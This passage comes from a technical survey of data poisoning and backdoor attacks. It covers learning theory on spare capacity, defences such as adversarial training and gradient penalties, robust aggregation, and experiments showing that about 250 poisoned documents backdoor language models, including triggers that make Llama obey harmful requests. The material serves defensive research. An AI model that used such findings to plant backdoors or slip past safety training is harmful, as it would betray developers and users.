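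The best possible attack is known exactly for a simple problem with one-dimensional, bell-shaped classes. It places all the poison at the two ends of the permitted region, with labels that pull the classifier the wrong way. The results reported for real datasets show a correlation but don't establish whether separation and room for poison cause the differences.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture allows the attacker to delete examples and target one prediction. Suya and colleagues therefore think it may be too pessimistic about attackers who can only add examples and want to lower overall accuracy. They also point out that n, the number of clean examples the best learner needs, is usually unknown.

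These results suggest two ways to make a dataset harder to poison. The first is to filter out extreme points, which limits what an attacker can add, but on Enron this only reduced the poisoned model's error from 34.8% to 28.8%. The second is to use better features, which can move the classes further apart. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks of increasing quality, the damage from poisoning fell as separation rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Those networks were trained on clean data, so the experiment does not cover an attacker who can also poison their training data.

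## Does spare capacity make backdoors possible?

Correctly labelled examples can counteract mislabelled ones only where both concern the same inputs. A backdoor attacker avoids this by choosing a trigger that clean data never contain. Suppose an attacker adds an odd character to ordinary spam emails and labels them "not spam". A filter trained on data that include these emails may let through every email with that character and handle all others correctly. Adding more clean email won't correct this, because none of it contains the character. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied which learning problems allow such an attack. They found that it requires spare capacity, meaning that the class of models must be able to learn something extra while still classifying all real data correctly.

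### The attacker's task

In Manoj and Blum's setting, there are two labels, and some classifier h* in the learner's class H labels everything correctly. The learner picks any classifier in H with the fewest training errors. A trigger is a function, patch, that changes an input but not its true label, so h*(patch(x)) = h*(x). Adding the odd character is a trigger in this sense because a spam email that contains it is still spam.

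The attacker knows the data distribution and h*, and chooses a trigger, a target label t and a number m. He draws m random examples whose true label is not t, adds the trigger to each, labels them t and puts them in the training set. For the attack to succeed, two conditions must hold however many clean examples the learner collects. Some classifier in H must fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error, and the trained classifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, assign t to at least a share 1 − ε of new triggered inputs. With enough clean data, the trained classifier is also accurate on ordinary inputs.

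### Memorisation capacity

The memorisation capacity of H around h* is the largest k for which there are k nonempty, non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier ĥ in H satisfies

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)]=1$$

where D is the distribution of real data. In words, it is the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that the class can label arbitrarily while staying correct on real data. A set is irrelevant if real inputs fall in it with probability zero. For backdoors, the only sets that count are those a permitted trigger can produce. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, because taking one input from each set gives k inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

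Memorising irrelevant sets is different from memorising rare examples, which in the long-tail theory have a small but positive probability. For example, a lookup table might have one entry for every yes-or-no question that people actually ask. To be accurate, it has to memorise whether Marander was born in Graz, but its memorisation capacity is zero because changing any entry makes it wrong about a real question. An attacker can still corrupt the entry about Marander with a false page. Conversely, a linear classifier trained on millions of examples may memorise none of them and still have an unused feature that an attacker can exploit. A model can therefore be right about rare cases without having the capacity that backdoors need.

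### Why capacity decides the outcome

Suppose the memorisation capacity is at least one. Then, for some trigger, H contains a classifier that gives every triggered input the label t and is still correct on real data. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so whichever classifier the learner picks must make none either. By a standard theorem, a classifier that fits enough random examples from one source is also accurate on new examples from that source. Here the source is the triggered inputs, and "accurate" means giving them the attacker's label. The number of poisoned examples needed is at most of order

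$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of clean examples does not appear in this formula because clean examples do not constrain triggered inputs. With a VC dimension of 10 and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the attacker needs about 200 poisoned examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 2% of a training set of 10,000 examples and 0.002% of a training set of ten million. If the capacity is k, the attacker can install k different triggers at once, each with its own target label.

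*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example is enough, with high probability, to backdoor a linear classifier if the example includes a strong enough pattern in a random direction. Manoj and Blum's formula does not explain why about 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, since a network's VC dimension normally grows with its number of parameters.

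If the capacity is zero, any classifier that gives the triggered inputs the label t must also misclassify some nonzero share of real data, and a large enough clean sample will include examples that expose the error. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is positive above 0.5, and the learner only has to choose a cut-off. The trigger moves every positive input to 0.501, and the attacker labels the results negative. With 100 clean examples, there is a 90% chance that none falls between 0.5 and 0.501. A cut-off just above 0.501 then fits all the training data, and the attack works. With 10,000 clean examples, about ten fall in that gap, and no cut-off fits both them and the poisoned examples. Zero capacity therefore rules out attacks that work no matter how much clean data there is, but a small training set may still be vulnerable.

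### Unused directions and filled spaces

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose inputs have three features, the third is zero in all real data, and the totals from the other two lie between −5 and 5. The weight on the third feature then has no effect on real inputs. An attacker can set that feature to 1 in some negative examples and label them positive. A weight of 10 on the third feature fits these examples, because it raises the total to at least 5 for every input where the attacker sets that feature to 1.

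Manoj and Blum show that if inputs have d dimensions and real data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s. If inputs have 1,000 features and real data lie in a 900-dimensional subspace, an attacker could install at least 100 separate triggers.

The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. If d is a million and s is 100, only about 1% of the length of a random trigger lies within the data's subspace. Such a trigger leaves true labels unchanged as long as that 1% is smaller than the margin γ, the distance between real data and the classifier's boundary. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works with high probability when d is at least of order s log(s/δ)/γ².

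The capacity is zero in their contrasting case. The classifiers are halfspaces, which are linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Real data fill a convex body, a solid shape without dents or holes, so that every small ball inside it has a positive probability. If the true boundary cuts through the body, any other boundary misclassifies a wedge that contains real data. Only the true classifier is correct everywhere, which leaves the attacker nothing to add. (Manoj and Blum exclude inputs that lie exactly on the boundary.)

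Capacity can be above zero even when the data fill the whole space, if the classifiers are flexible enough. Suppose inputs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner's classifiers can switch label up to 20 times along the line, while the true classifier switches four times. Changing the label of a single point takes two switches, so the 16 spare switches are enough to label eight single points at will. Any single point has probability zero, so the capacity is at least eight.

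Image classifiers probably have spare capacity, because photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values and neural networks are very flexible. Manoj and Blum do not calculate this capacity for any network.

### Adversarial training when the triggers are known

The attack assumes a learner that only tries to fit its training labels. A learner that knows the set of possible triggers can do better by minimising the robust loss, which is the share of training examples that some possible trigger would make the classifier get wrong:

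$$\mathcal L(\hat h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\text{patch}}\ \mathbf 1\{\hat h(\text{patch}(x))\ne y\}$$

This is adversarial training. To have a low robust loss on clean spam, the classifier must still answer "spam" after someone adds the odd character, but to fit the poisoned emails, it must answer "not spam" to the same kind of input. If there are many poisoned examples, no classifier has a low robust loss, and the learner can reject the training set as corrupted. If the learner reaches a low robust loss on enough data, the classifier resists every trigger in the set used for adversarial training.

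Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows exactly which triggers leave true labels unchanged, although it does not know h*. This assumption is reasonable when classes are far apart and triggers are small changes to pixel values. It would not cover the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto photographs, unless the developer had thought to include hats. The theorem also requires that the robust loss has a finite VC dimension and that the learner can minimise it, which may take too much computation. Manoj and Blum note that the theorem does not automatically cover deep networks, where VC arguments fail to explain accuracy on new data.

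They tried the method on a small network anyway, using MNIST digits with a faint X in the corner as the trigger and "0" as the target label.

| Poisoned share of training set | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Test error, adversarial training | Training robust loss, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
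| 15% | 100% | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 6% | 41% |

With ordinary training, the error on clean test digits stayed at 1% to 2%, so a developer could not have detected the backdoor from it. The robust loss rose with the amount of poison, but a developer who saw 13% would recognise a problem only if they knew that clean data give 9%. At that level detection mattered little, because adversarial training had already blocked the backdoor. MNIST is an easy test, since adversarial training reduces accuracy only slightly there, even on clean data.

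### Filtering and robust learning

A developer could instead try to delete the poisoned examples before training. Manoj and Blum prove that, when the learner knows the possible triggers, this is almost the same problem as learning a robust classifier from the poisoned data.

The direction from filtering to robust learning is straightforward. Suppose at most a third of the training set is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and removes enough poison that some classifier has a low robust loss on the remaining examples. Minimising that loss then gives a robust classifier.

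For the other direction, the developer splits the training set at random into two halves and runs the robust learner on each. The developer then applies each classifier to the half it was not trained on and deletes every example whose recorded label differs from the prediction. A robust classifier predicts correctly despite triggers, so its predictions differ from nearly all the false labels. With 9,000 clean examples, 1,000 poisoned ones and an error of 1%, this deletes about 990 poisoned examples and 90 clean ones. The proof covers training sets in which up to a sixth of the examples are poisoned. It requires a learner that tolerates twice the actual share of poison, partly because one half may by chance receive more than half of the poisoned examples.

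The equivalence means that robust learning cannot avoid the difficulty of identifying poison, since anyone with a robust learning method could turn it into a filter. It does not show that either problem can be solved. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed, and extends to computing time only where the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as it can for some linear classifiers.

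The equivalence also does not protect rare groups. The guarantee limits what share of the clean examples the filter deletes, but not which ones. The 90 deleted examples could include all 45 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the clean data. Real filters have similarly removed minority examples along with poison.

### What a gradient penalty costs

Spare capacity is by definition unnecessary for accuracy on real data, so a developer who could remove only that capacity would lose no accuracy, but practical methods are less selective. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) analyses one of these methods in kernel ridge regression, which theorists use as a model of very wide neural networks. Kernel ridge regression predicts an input's label from the input's similarity to each training example, and a parameter λ limits how closely it fits the training labels.

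Suppose the attacker adds m near-identical poisoned examples with label y_t to a training set, for a total of n. If clean examples have a negligible effect on the triggered input, the poison shifts the prediction there by

$$\Delta f=k_0\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k_\zeta m}$$

where k₀ is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, and k_ζ is the poison's similarity to itself. The shift reaches half its maximum when m = nλ/k_ζ. With λ = 0.001 and k_ζ = 1, that takes ten poisoned examples among 10,000 but 1,000 among a million. More clean data therefore helps when λ is fixed, whereas it does not in Manoj and Blum's setting, where the learner fits every example exactly. If the developer reduces λ in proportion to 1/n, the required number of poisoned examples is constant again.

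The defence penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is large when a small change to the input greatly changes the loss. Backdoors depend on this kind of sensitivity. Granziol measures the cost by the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can fit:

$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa)=\mathrm{tr}\big[K(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)^{-1}\big]$$

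Here K contains the similarities between training examples, G depends on how quickly those similarities change with the input, and κ is the strength of the penalty. Raising κ enlarges the matrix inside the inverse, so the degrees of freedom fall. The model also fits its training data less well, by Granziol's theorem.

The penalty can weaken the model's fit to rare clean examples more than its fit to the poison. With a linear kernel, the penalty increases λ. Suppose the data consist of groups of near-identical examples, and the groups have nothing in common. In the notation of the formula above, the model reproduces a share g/(g + λ) of the label of a group with g examples.

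| Group | Share of label fitted, λ = 1 | Share of label fitted, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 honest examples | 99% | 98% |
| 10 poisoned examples | 91% | 83% |
| 1 honest example | 50% | 33% |

In this invented case, the penalty weakens the poison's effect slightly and the singleton's severely. With other kernels, the penalty is more selective and mostly suppresses predictions that change over short distances. Fitting a rare example whose label differs from those of its neighbours requires such a change.

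Granziol's theorems cover one penalty and measure the fit to training data, not accuracy on new data. They therefore don't establish Granziol's broader conclusions that the trade-off is unavoidable and that no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power. A penalty that stops a model from fitting noise can raise test accuracy, as the one used by Becker and colleagues did on ImageNet. The proof that sensitivity shrinks during training also accounts only for the penalty's effect, not the opposing effect of fitting the poisoned labels.

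In Granziol's experiments with deep networks on CIFAR images, however, stronger penalties always lowered test accuracy. The table shows results with 2% of the data poisoned. Granziol also randomly cropped and flipped the training images, which helped substantially when combined with the penalty.

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Backdoor success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Backdoor success, 450 epochs |
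|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs (passes through the training data), the strongest penalty had nearly disabled the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for longer recovered 3.9 of those points but also restored most of the backdoor. Granziol sees some improvement in the trade-off from longer training, but the table supports a small one at most. At a backdoor success rate of about 82%, accuracy was 1.4 points higher with longer training, but at about 71% there was almost no difference.

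### Which backdoors can poisoned data install?

Manoj and Blum's learner always finds a classifier that fits the training set, however much computation that takes. Real training has to finish in a reasonable time, which limits what an attacker can install. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses this limit to address a worry about sophisticated triggers. The trigger could be any input that satisfies a secret rule, rather than one odd character. If the rule worked like a digital signature, the attacker could produce new triggers at will, and no defender could work out the rule from examples.

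Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot achieve this if the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned data. Suppose that training on 1,000 labelled examples installs the backdoor. The resulting model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of his own can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. Efficient training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

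The proof makes several assumptions about the attack:

- The attacker's training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which he will use the backdoor.
- Nothing else in training depends on the secret rule, including the network's starting values and the random choices made along the way.
- The model does not consult an outside service to check for triggers.

This excludes attackers who write the backdoor directly into the model's weights, tamper with the randomness used in training, or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method of this kind.

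The defender must be able to inspect the whole model, know the training procedure except for the rule, and be able to tell when the backdoor has fired. The defender also needs at least as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution. The need for these examples is the most demanding assumption, because a developer who does not suspect a backdoor has no triggers to learn from, and an attacker can make triggers rare.

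In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographic. With the cryptographic rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly. The models had enough capacity to memorise much of the poison, but memorising it did not give the attacker a backdoor that worked on new triggers.

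## Are larger models easier to poison?

Models with more parameters usually have more spare capacity, which may make them easier to poison. Theory and experiments partly support this. The size of the effect depends on how much clean data the larger model trains on, and on whether researchers measure poisoning by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the data.

Extra parameters can make linear models easier to poison, even when the developer uses a defence. Hoang (2024) proves in *The poison of dimensionality* that, above a certain model size, an attacker can turn any model they choose into a point where training stops, even if the developer combines the gradients with a robust rule instead of averaging them.

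### Honest gradients in many dimensions

In linear regression with D parameters, each input is a list of D numbers, and an example's gradient lies along the same line as its input. Suppose training has reached a wrong model α when the true model is β. Together, the gradients from unpoisoned examples should move the parameters from α towards β. But if inputs are equally likely to point in every direction and D is large, almost every gradient is nearly at right angles to the line from α to β. On average, only about 0.8/√D of a gradient's length lies along that line, which is 0.08% for a million parameters. The rest points in random directions and mostly cancels out when the gradients are added together.

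An attacker can choose inputs that point in exactly the direction they want, so a poisoned example can have about √D times as much influence as an honest one. With H honest examples and P poisoned ones, the attack should begin to succeed when P√D exceeds H, or when D exceeds H²/P².

Hoang considers two robust rules. The clipped mean shortens every gradient longer than some limit to that limit before averaging. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. As long as honest examples outnumber poisoned ones, neither rule lets an attacker set the combined gradient to whatever he likes. The theorem shows that he may still be able to choose the model. It covers linear and logistic regression with at least 1,024 parameters, and requires

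$$D\ \ge\ 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H\ \ge\ 6272\,D\ln D$$

For any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the honest examples, there is then a set of P poisoned examples that makes the combined gradient at the target exactly zero. Training that reaches such a stationary point stays there.

The proof for the geometric median treats each gradient as pulling the median towards itself with a force of one, whatever the gradient's length. A gradient exactly at the median can resist a force of up to one in any direction. If the attacker supplies P examples whose gradients are zero at the target, they hold the median at zero unless the honest pulls add up to more than P. Because honest gradients are nearly at right angles to any given direction, their expected total pull is at most 12H/√D. The condition on H keeps the random part below a further H/√D. The target is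 therefore stationary when 13H/√D is at most P, and squaring this gives the condition on D.

In linear regression, the attacker can do this with ordinary-looking inputs by drawing them from the same distribution as the honest ones and labelling each with the target model's prediction. Against the clipped mean, he instead needs gradients that cancel the sum of the honest gradients.

If there are 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, D meets the condition at about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure when trained on web data.

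### What the theorem leaves open

At 1.7 million parameters, the condition on H requires roughly 150 billion honest examples, so the theorem says little about datasets of ordinary size. Hoang adds a remark for the overparameterised case, in which honest examples are too few to meet that condition. The attack then works if P is at least 728√(H ln D), so the share of poison it needs shrinks as the data grow. With 100 honest examples per poisoned one, however, this still takes about 76 billion honest examples. (The proof seems to need a constant larger by a factor of √2, which would double that figure.)

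These huge numbers come from generous constants in the proof. If the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and the labels contain no noise, the honest pulls add up to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64\,H^2}{D}+H}$$

With 10,000 parameters and 30,000 honest examples, the total is about 295, so 300 poisoned examples would be enough to make the target stationary under the geometric median. This is an estimate rather than a theorem, but it suggests that the problem arises with far smaller models and datasets.

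The proof has a gap for logistic regression with the clipped mean. It assumes that an attacker can produce any gradient with a suitable example. This is true of linear regression but not of logistic regression, because Lu and colleagues' bound limits what a single example can contribute. The result for the geometric median still holds because it needs only zero gradients, which an input of all zeros provides. For the clipped mean, the theorem needs a further restriction on the target.

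Training also may not reach the attacker's target, even if that target is a stationary point. Gradient descent that starts elsewhere may converge to a better model without coming near the target.

Real inputs also don't point equally in all directions. If they vary mainly in a few directions, honest gradients are more closely aligned there, and the total number of parameters overstates the attacker's advantage. Honest gradients don't oppose the attacker in directions absent from honest inputs, and backdoors exploit this kind of spare capacity.

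Hoang offers only a conjecture for neural networks. For a given input, a classifier's gradient can take only one value per label, so the threshold might be H²/P² times the number of labels. That would be about 500 million parameters, ignoring constants, for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and has 100 honest examples per poisoned one. Hoang expects the true threshold to be higher, because an attacker may be unable to produce the gradients he needs and a network's gradients do not point equally in all directions. His advice that models in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters therefore goes well beyond what he proves.

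He also conjectures that a developer could raise the threshold by computing one gradient per source instead of one per example. H and P would then be numbers of sources, and if every honest source supplied 1,000 examples, the threshold would rise about a thousandfold. This assumes that honest sources agree with one another.

### Training on fewer features

If extra dimensions help the attacker, a developer can respond by discarding some. Hoang tested this by keeping only the first d features of synthetic data in which the true weight of the i-th feature was 1/√i. Discarding features loses information. With 5,000 features, the first 100 account for 57% of the variation in the labels, and the first 1,000 for 82%.

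The experiments used 5,000 honest examples and two other robust rules. One takes the median gradient value for each parameter. The other, the trimmed mean, discards the P highest and P lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The poisoned gradients pushed the model directly away from the truth.

As the number of features, d, increased, the error under attack first fell, because the model gained useful features, and then rose until it exceeded the error of a model with every parameter set to zero. With more poison, the error was lowest at a smaller d. Under the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression. The median was more robust, but less than 1% poison still badly damaged a logistic regression with 1,000 features.

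For two poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones, the theorem's threshold is about a billion parameters, but these models had at most 5,000 parameters. So a model far below the threshold is not necessarily safe. One likely reason is that when a model has nearly as many parameters as there are clean examples, the clean data barely determine its parameters, and a small bias in the gradient can change them a lot.

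The simulated attacker was also stronger than one who can only plant data. It changed the direction of its gradients at every step to point away from the true parameters, whereas the gradient of a fixed example in linear regression always lies along the same line.

A similar pattern appeared on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Hoang turned each picture's 784 pixels into d random features and trained a linear classifier on them with the trimmed mean. With poison at 1% or less, the error fell and then rose as d grew, and the largest models did very badly.

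In the synthetic setting, the developer knew which features carried the most information. On long-tailed data, a feature that matters only for a rare subpopulation adds little to overall accuracy, so a developer who ranked features by average usefulness would discard it early. Reducing the number of dimensions may therefore lower accuracy on the rare cases that a model would otherwise have to memorise.

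### Larger networks on the same data

Larger neural networks also tend to be more vulnerable to poisoning than smaller ones trained on the same data. Gupta and colleagues, whose attacks on a toxic-comment classifier hardly affected the smallest groups, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments across three datasets. The table shows how much more accuracy the largest model lost on the attacked group, on average, than the smallest model did.

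| Dataset and task | Models | One false label per true one | Two false labels per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income records) | Logistic regression and small networks | 82% greater | 89% greater |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | BERT Tiny to DistilBERT | 27% greater | 45% greater |
| CelebA (sex of the person pictured) | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 | No difference | 22% greater |

A larger model might lose more accuracy because it was more accurate before the attack. To check this, Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy after the attack, with two false labels per true one. DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups of comments, and the largest CelebA model was less accurate than the smallest on six of eight groups. These counts are only modest evidence, because if size made no difference and the groups were independent, counts at least this high would occur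 about 6% and 14% of the time, respectively.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups of comments. Among 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhism, the attack lowered BERT Tiny's accuracy by two percentage points and BERT Medium's by 82. In the largest groups, the models' drops in accuracy differed by only about two points, because there were enough false labels to shift even an inflexible model.

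The number of examples alone does not explain this pattern. In a group of 3,111 toxic comments about Black people, the models' losses differed by at most 22 points. Gupta and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise some groups more readily, but they did not measure memorisation. They also cite 2024 experiments in which Bowen and others found that larger language models were generally easier to backdoor, except in the Gemma-2 family.

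### Larger models on more data

Developers usually train larger models on more data, which might dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues found little sign of such dilution for their gibberish backdoor, which worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

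They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents. To test for the backdoor, they measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity of a model's text, a standard score of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size.

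In the main runs, larger models were trained on more data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the models with 600 million and two billion parameters on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, so dilution had little effect over that fourfold range.

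"Near-constant" is a loose description, because the researchers tried only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. The number needed could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the clean data grew nearly 22-fold. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, which suggests that the number needed grew by less than that. The larger models therefore took about as many poisoned documents to backdoor as the smaller ones, but those documents made up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller.

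Souly and colleagues found similar results with other behaviours. They resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The backdoor changed accuracy on eight standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

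They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. According to the formula they fitted to the results, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that small changes to the data or fitting method can produce a different formula.

Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In an experiment that used poisoned examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, raising the learning rate (the size of each update) 16-fold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

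### What later training removes

Developers normally train a model further after it has learned from web text and before they release it to the public, and this can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the switch to German slowly faded. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though the attack had at first worked almost every time with every mixture.

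Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the researchers used 2,000 German questions with English answers. After this training, Pythia almost never responded to the trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. But these examples directly discouraged answers in German, and a developer who does not suspect a particular behaviour may not train against it.

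It is less clear how model size affects a backdoor's survival through later training. Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others (2024) in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but those researchers had inserted the backdoors after the initial training. In experiments by Zhang and others (2024), backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), triggers for more complex behaviour also rarely worked after the final stage of training. The 250-document result therefore shows how little poison can install a simple backdoor during initial training, but it does not establish how much is needed to compromise a finished product.

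### Why more clean data did not help

Clean documents never contain the trigger, so they give the model no examples of how to respond to it. This is why Manoj and Blum's bound on the number of poisoned examples does not depend on the number of clean ones. It also explains much of the apparent conflict between the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed for an attack and the Lethal Dose Conjecture, under which the tolerable number can grow in proportion to the training set.

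The outcome should be different when clean data cover the same question as the poison. If 100 documents in a million name a country's capital, a corpus 100 times larger will contain about 10,000 that do, and an attacker who wants to change the answer will need far more false documents. But a larger corpus may add new rare subjects rather than more pages about Marander, so it may offer no protection for isolated facts, as with triggers.

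The Llama fine-tuning experiments included clean examples closely related to the attack, in which harmful requests without the trigger were followed by refusals, but Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of these and poisoned examples. Only the number of harmless requests grew 100-fold, so the experiments did not test whether more refusals would have changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

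Hoang's theorem concerns the ratio of honest to poisoned examples, but it also implies that when models grow with their data, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows less than proportionally. That number is on the order of H/√D, where H is the number of honest examples and D is the size of the model. If D grows in proportion to H, the number grows only as √H. A 22-fold increase in data would then raise it about 4.7-fold, and the share of poison needed would fall by the same factor. This growth is still faster than in the language-model experiments, which involved a different attack and no robust rule.

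The other reason the experiments do not refute the conjecture is that they included no defence. The conjecture describes what the best possible defence could tolerate, whereas Souly and colleagues trained their models in the standard way. Partitioning the data, training a model on each part and taking a vote would make tolerance grow with the corpus, but each model would have far less training data. To guarantee that 250 inserted documents could not change an answer, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models. Splitting the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens into 1,000 parts would leave 260 million for each. At the same ratio of data to parameters, that is enough to train a model with only 13 million parameters.

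## Why does disagreement among honest contributors help fake ones?

Correct examples can outvote false ones only if the correct examples agree. When many people or machines contribute to a model, honest contributions often conflict, and an attacker can disguise false ones as a minority view.

In the earlier example of ten numbers, the two unusual ones could have come from attackers or from an honest minority, and the server could not distinguish the two cases. The same reasoning gives a general limit on how accurately a server can estimate the honest average.

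Suppose N − f of N contributors send −D and the other f send D, and at most f are Byzantine. The honest average is −D if the smaller group is Byzantine, and −D + 2fD/(N − f) if it is honest and f members of the larger group are Byzantine instead. The server cannot avoid an error of at least half the difference, which is

$$\frac{fD}{N-f}$$

If eight of ten contributors send −1 and two send 1, for example, the honest average is −1 if the two attackers sent 1, and −0.5 if they sent −1. Any estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of these cases, and a randomly chosen estimate has an expected error at least that large in one of them. If the values were −0.01 and 0.01, this minimum error would be only 0.0025, so attackers can do little harm when honest contributors nearly agree. Agreement no longer protects the server once attackers make up half of the contributors. If five contributors send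 0 and five send a million, either group could be the honest one. The honest contributors agree perfectly in both cases, but the server may still be wrong by half a million.

Attackers can do harm by sending ordinary numbers. When the honest average is −0.5, they send −1, as most honest contributors do, which makes the honest minority look like a possible attack. The server could escape this dilemma by estimating the honest median, which is −1 in both cases, but it would gain that robustness by giving the minority's view no weight.

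El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, extended this kind of limit to training. They proved that learning together without a trusted server is equivalent to approximately agreeing on an average. They rate an algorithm by a constant C, meaning that its error is at most C times the largest disagreement between any two honest participants. For the ten contributors, C must be at least 0.25. If every honest contributor sent −1, they do not disagree, so the algorithm must return exactly −1. In the other case, honest numbers differ by 2 and that answer is wrong by 0.5, which is 0.25 times the disagreement.

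In general, this argument shows that C cannot be below f/(N − f). El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved a limit twice as high for networks where the attacker can delay messages. One explanation is that a participant may have to act on only eight of the ten messages, and the two missing ones may come from the same honest minority as the two unusual ones that arrived.

### How much honest gradients differ

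In training, contributors send gradients instead of single numbers, and honest gradients can differ greatly in size as well as direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who argue against the safety of large models, cite evidence that the sizes of gradients from language data follow a power law. Some honest gradients are therefore enormous, so size alone does not identify an attacker.

Theorists describe these differences with a bound called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. For every setting θ of the parameters, it requires

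$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\big\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\big\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2$$

H is the set of honest contributors, L_i is the loss on contributor i's data, and L_H is the average of these losses over H. The average gradient is zero at the best model for the honest contributors, so G² limits their disagreement there. The B² term allows more disagreement as the model gets further from that point.

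Much of the earlier theoretical work set B to zero. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this excludes even simple linear regression. In its example, one honest contributor's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The average is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4, which no fixed G can bound for every θ. Setting G to 0 and B to 1 describes the example exactly.

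With B at zero, the argument about two possible honest groups gives a limit that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, had already proved. If f of n contributors are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

where the error is the average honest loss above its minimum, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply that loss curves. The limit holds however long training lasts.

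The bound limits only the average spread of the contributors' gradients, so a small group can be far from everyone else without breaking it. By a rough calculation, one contributor in 100 can differ from the rest by about 10G, and four can differ by about 5G. Including their gradients changes the average by about 0.1G or 0.2G respectively, or G√(f/n) for f such contributors out of n. For a quadratic loss, such an error increases the loss in proportion to its square divided by μ. A smaller group of attackers can therefore send more extreme gradients without breaking the bound, but it does less damage.

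### Attackers who copy honest contributors

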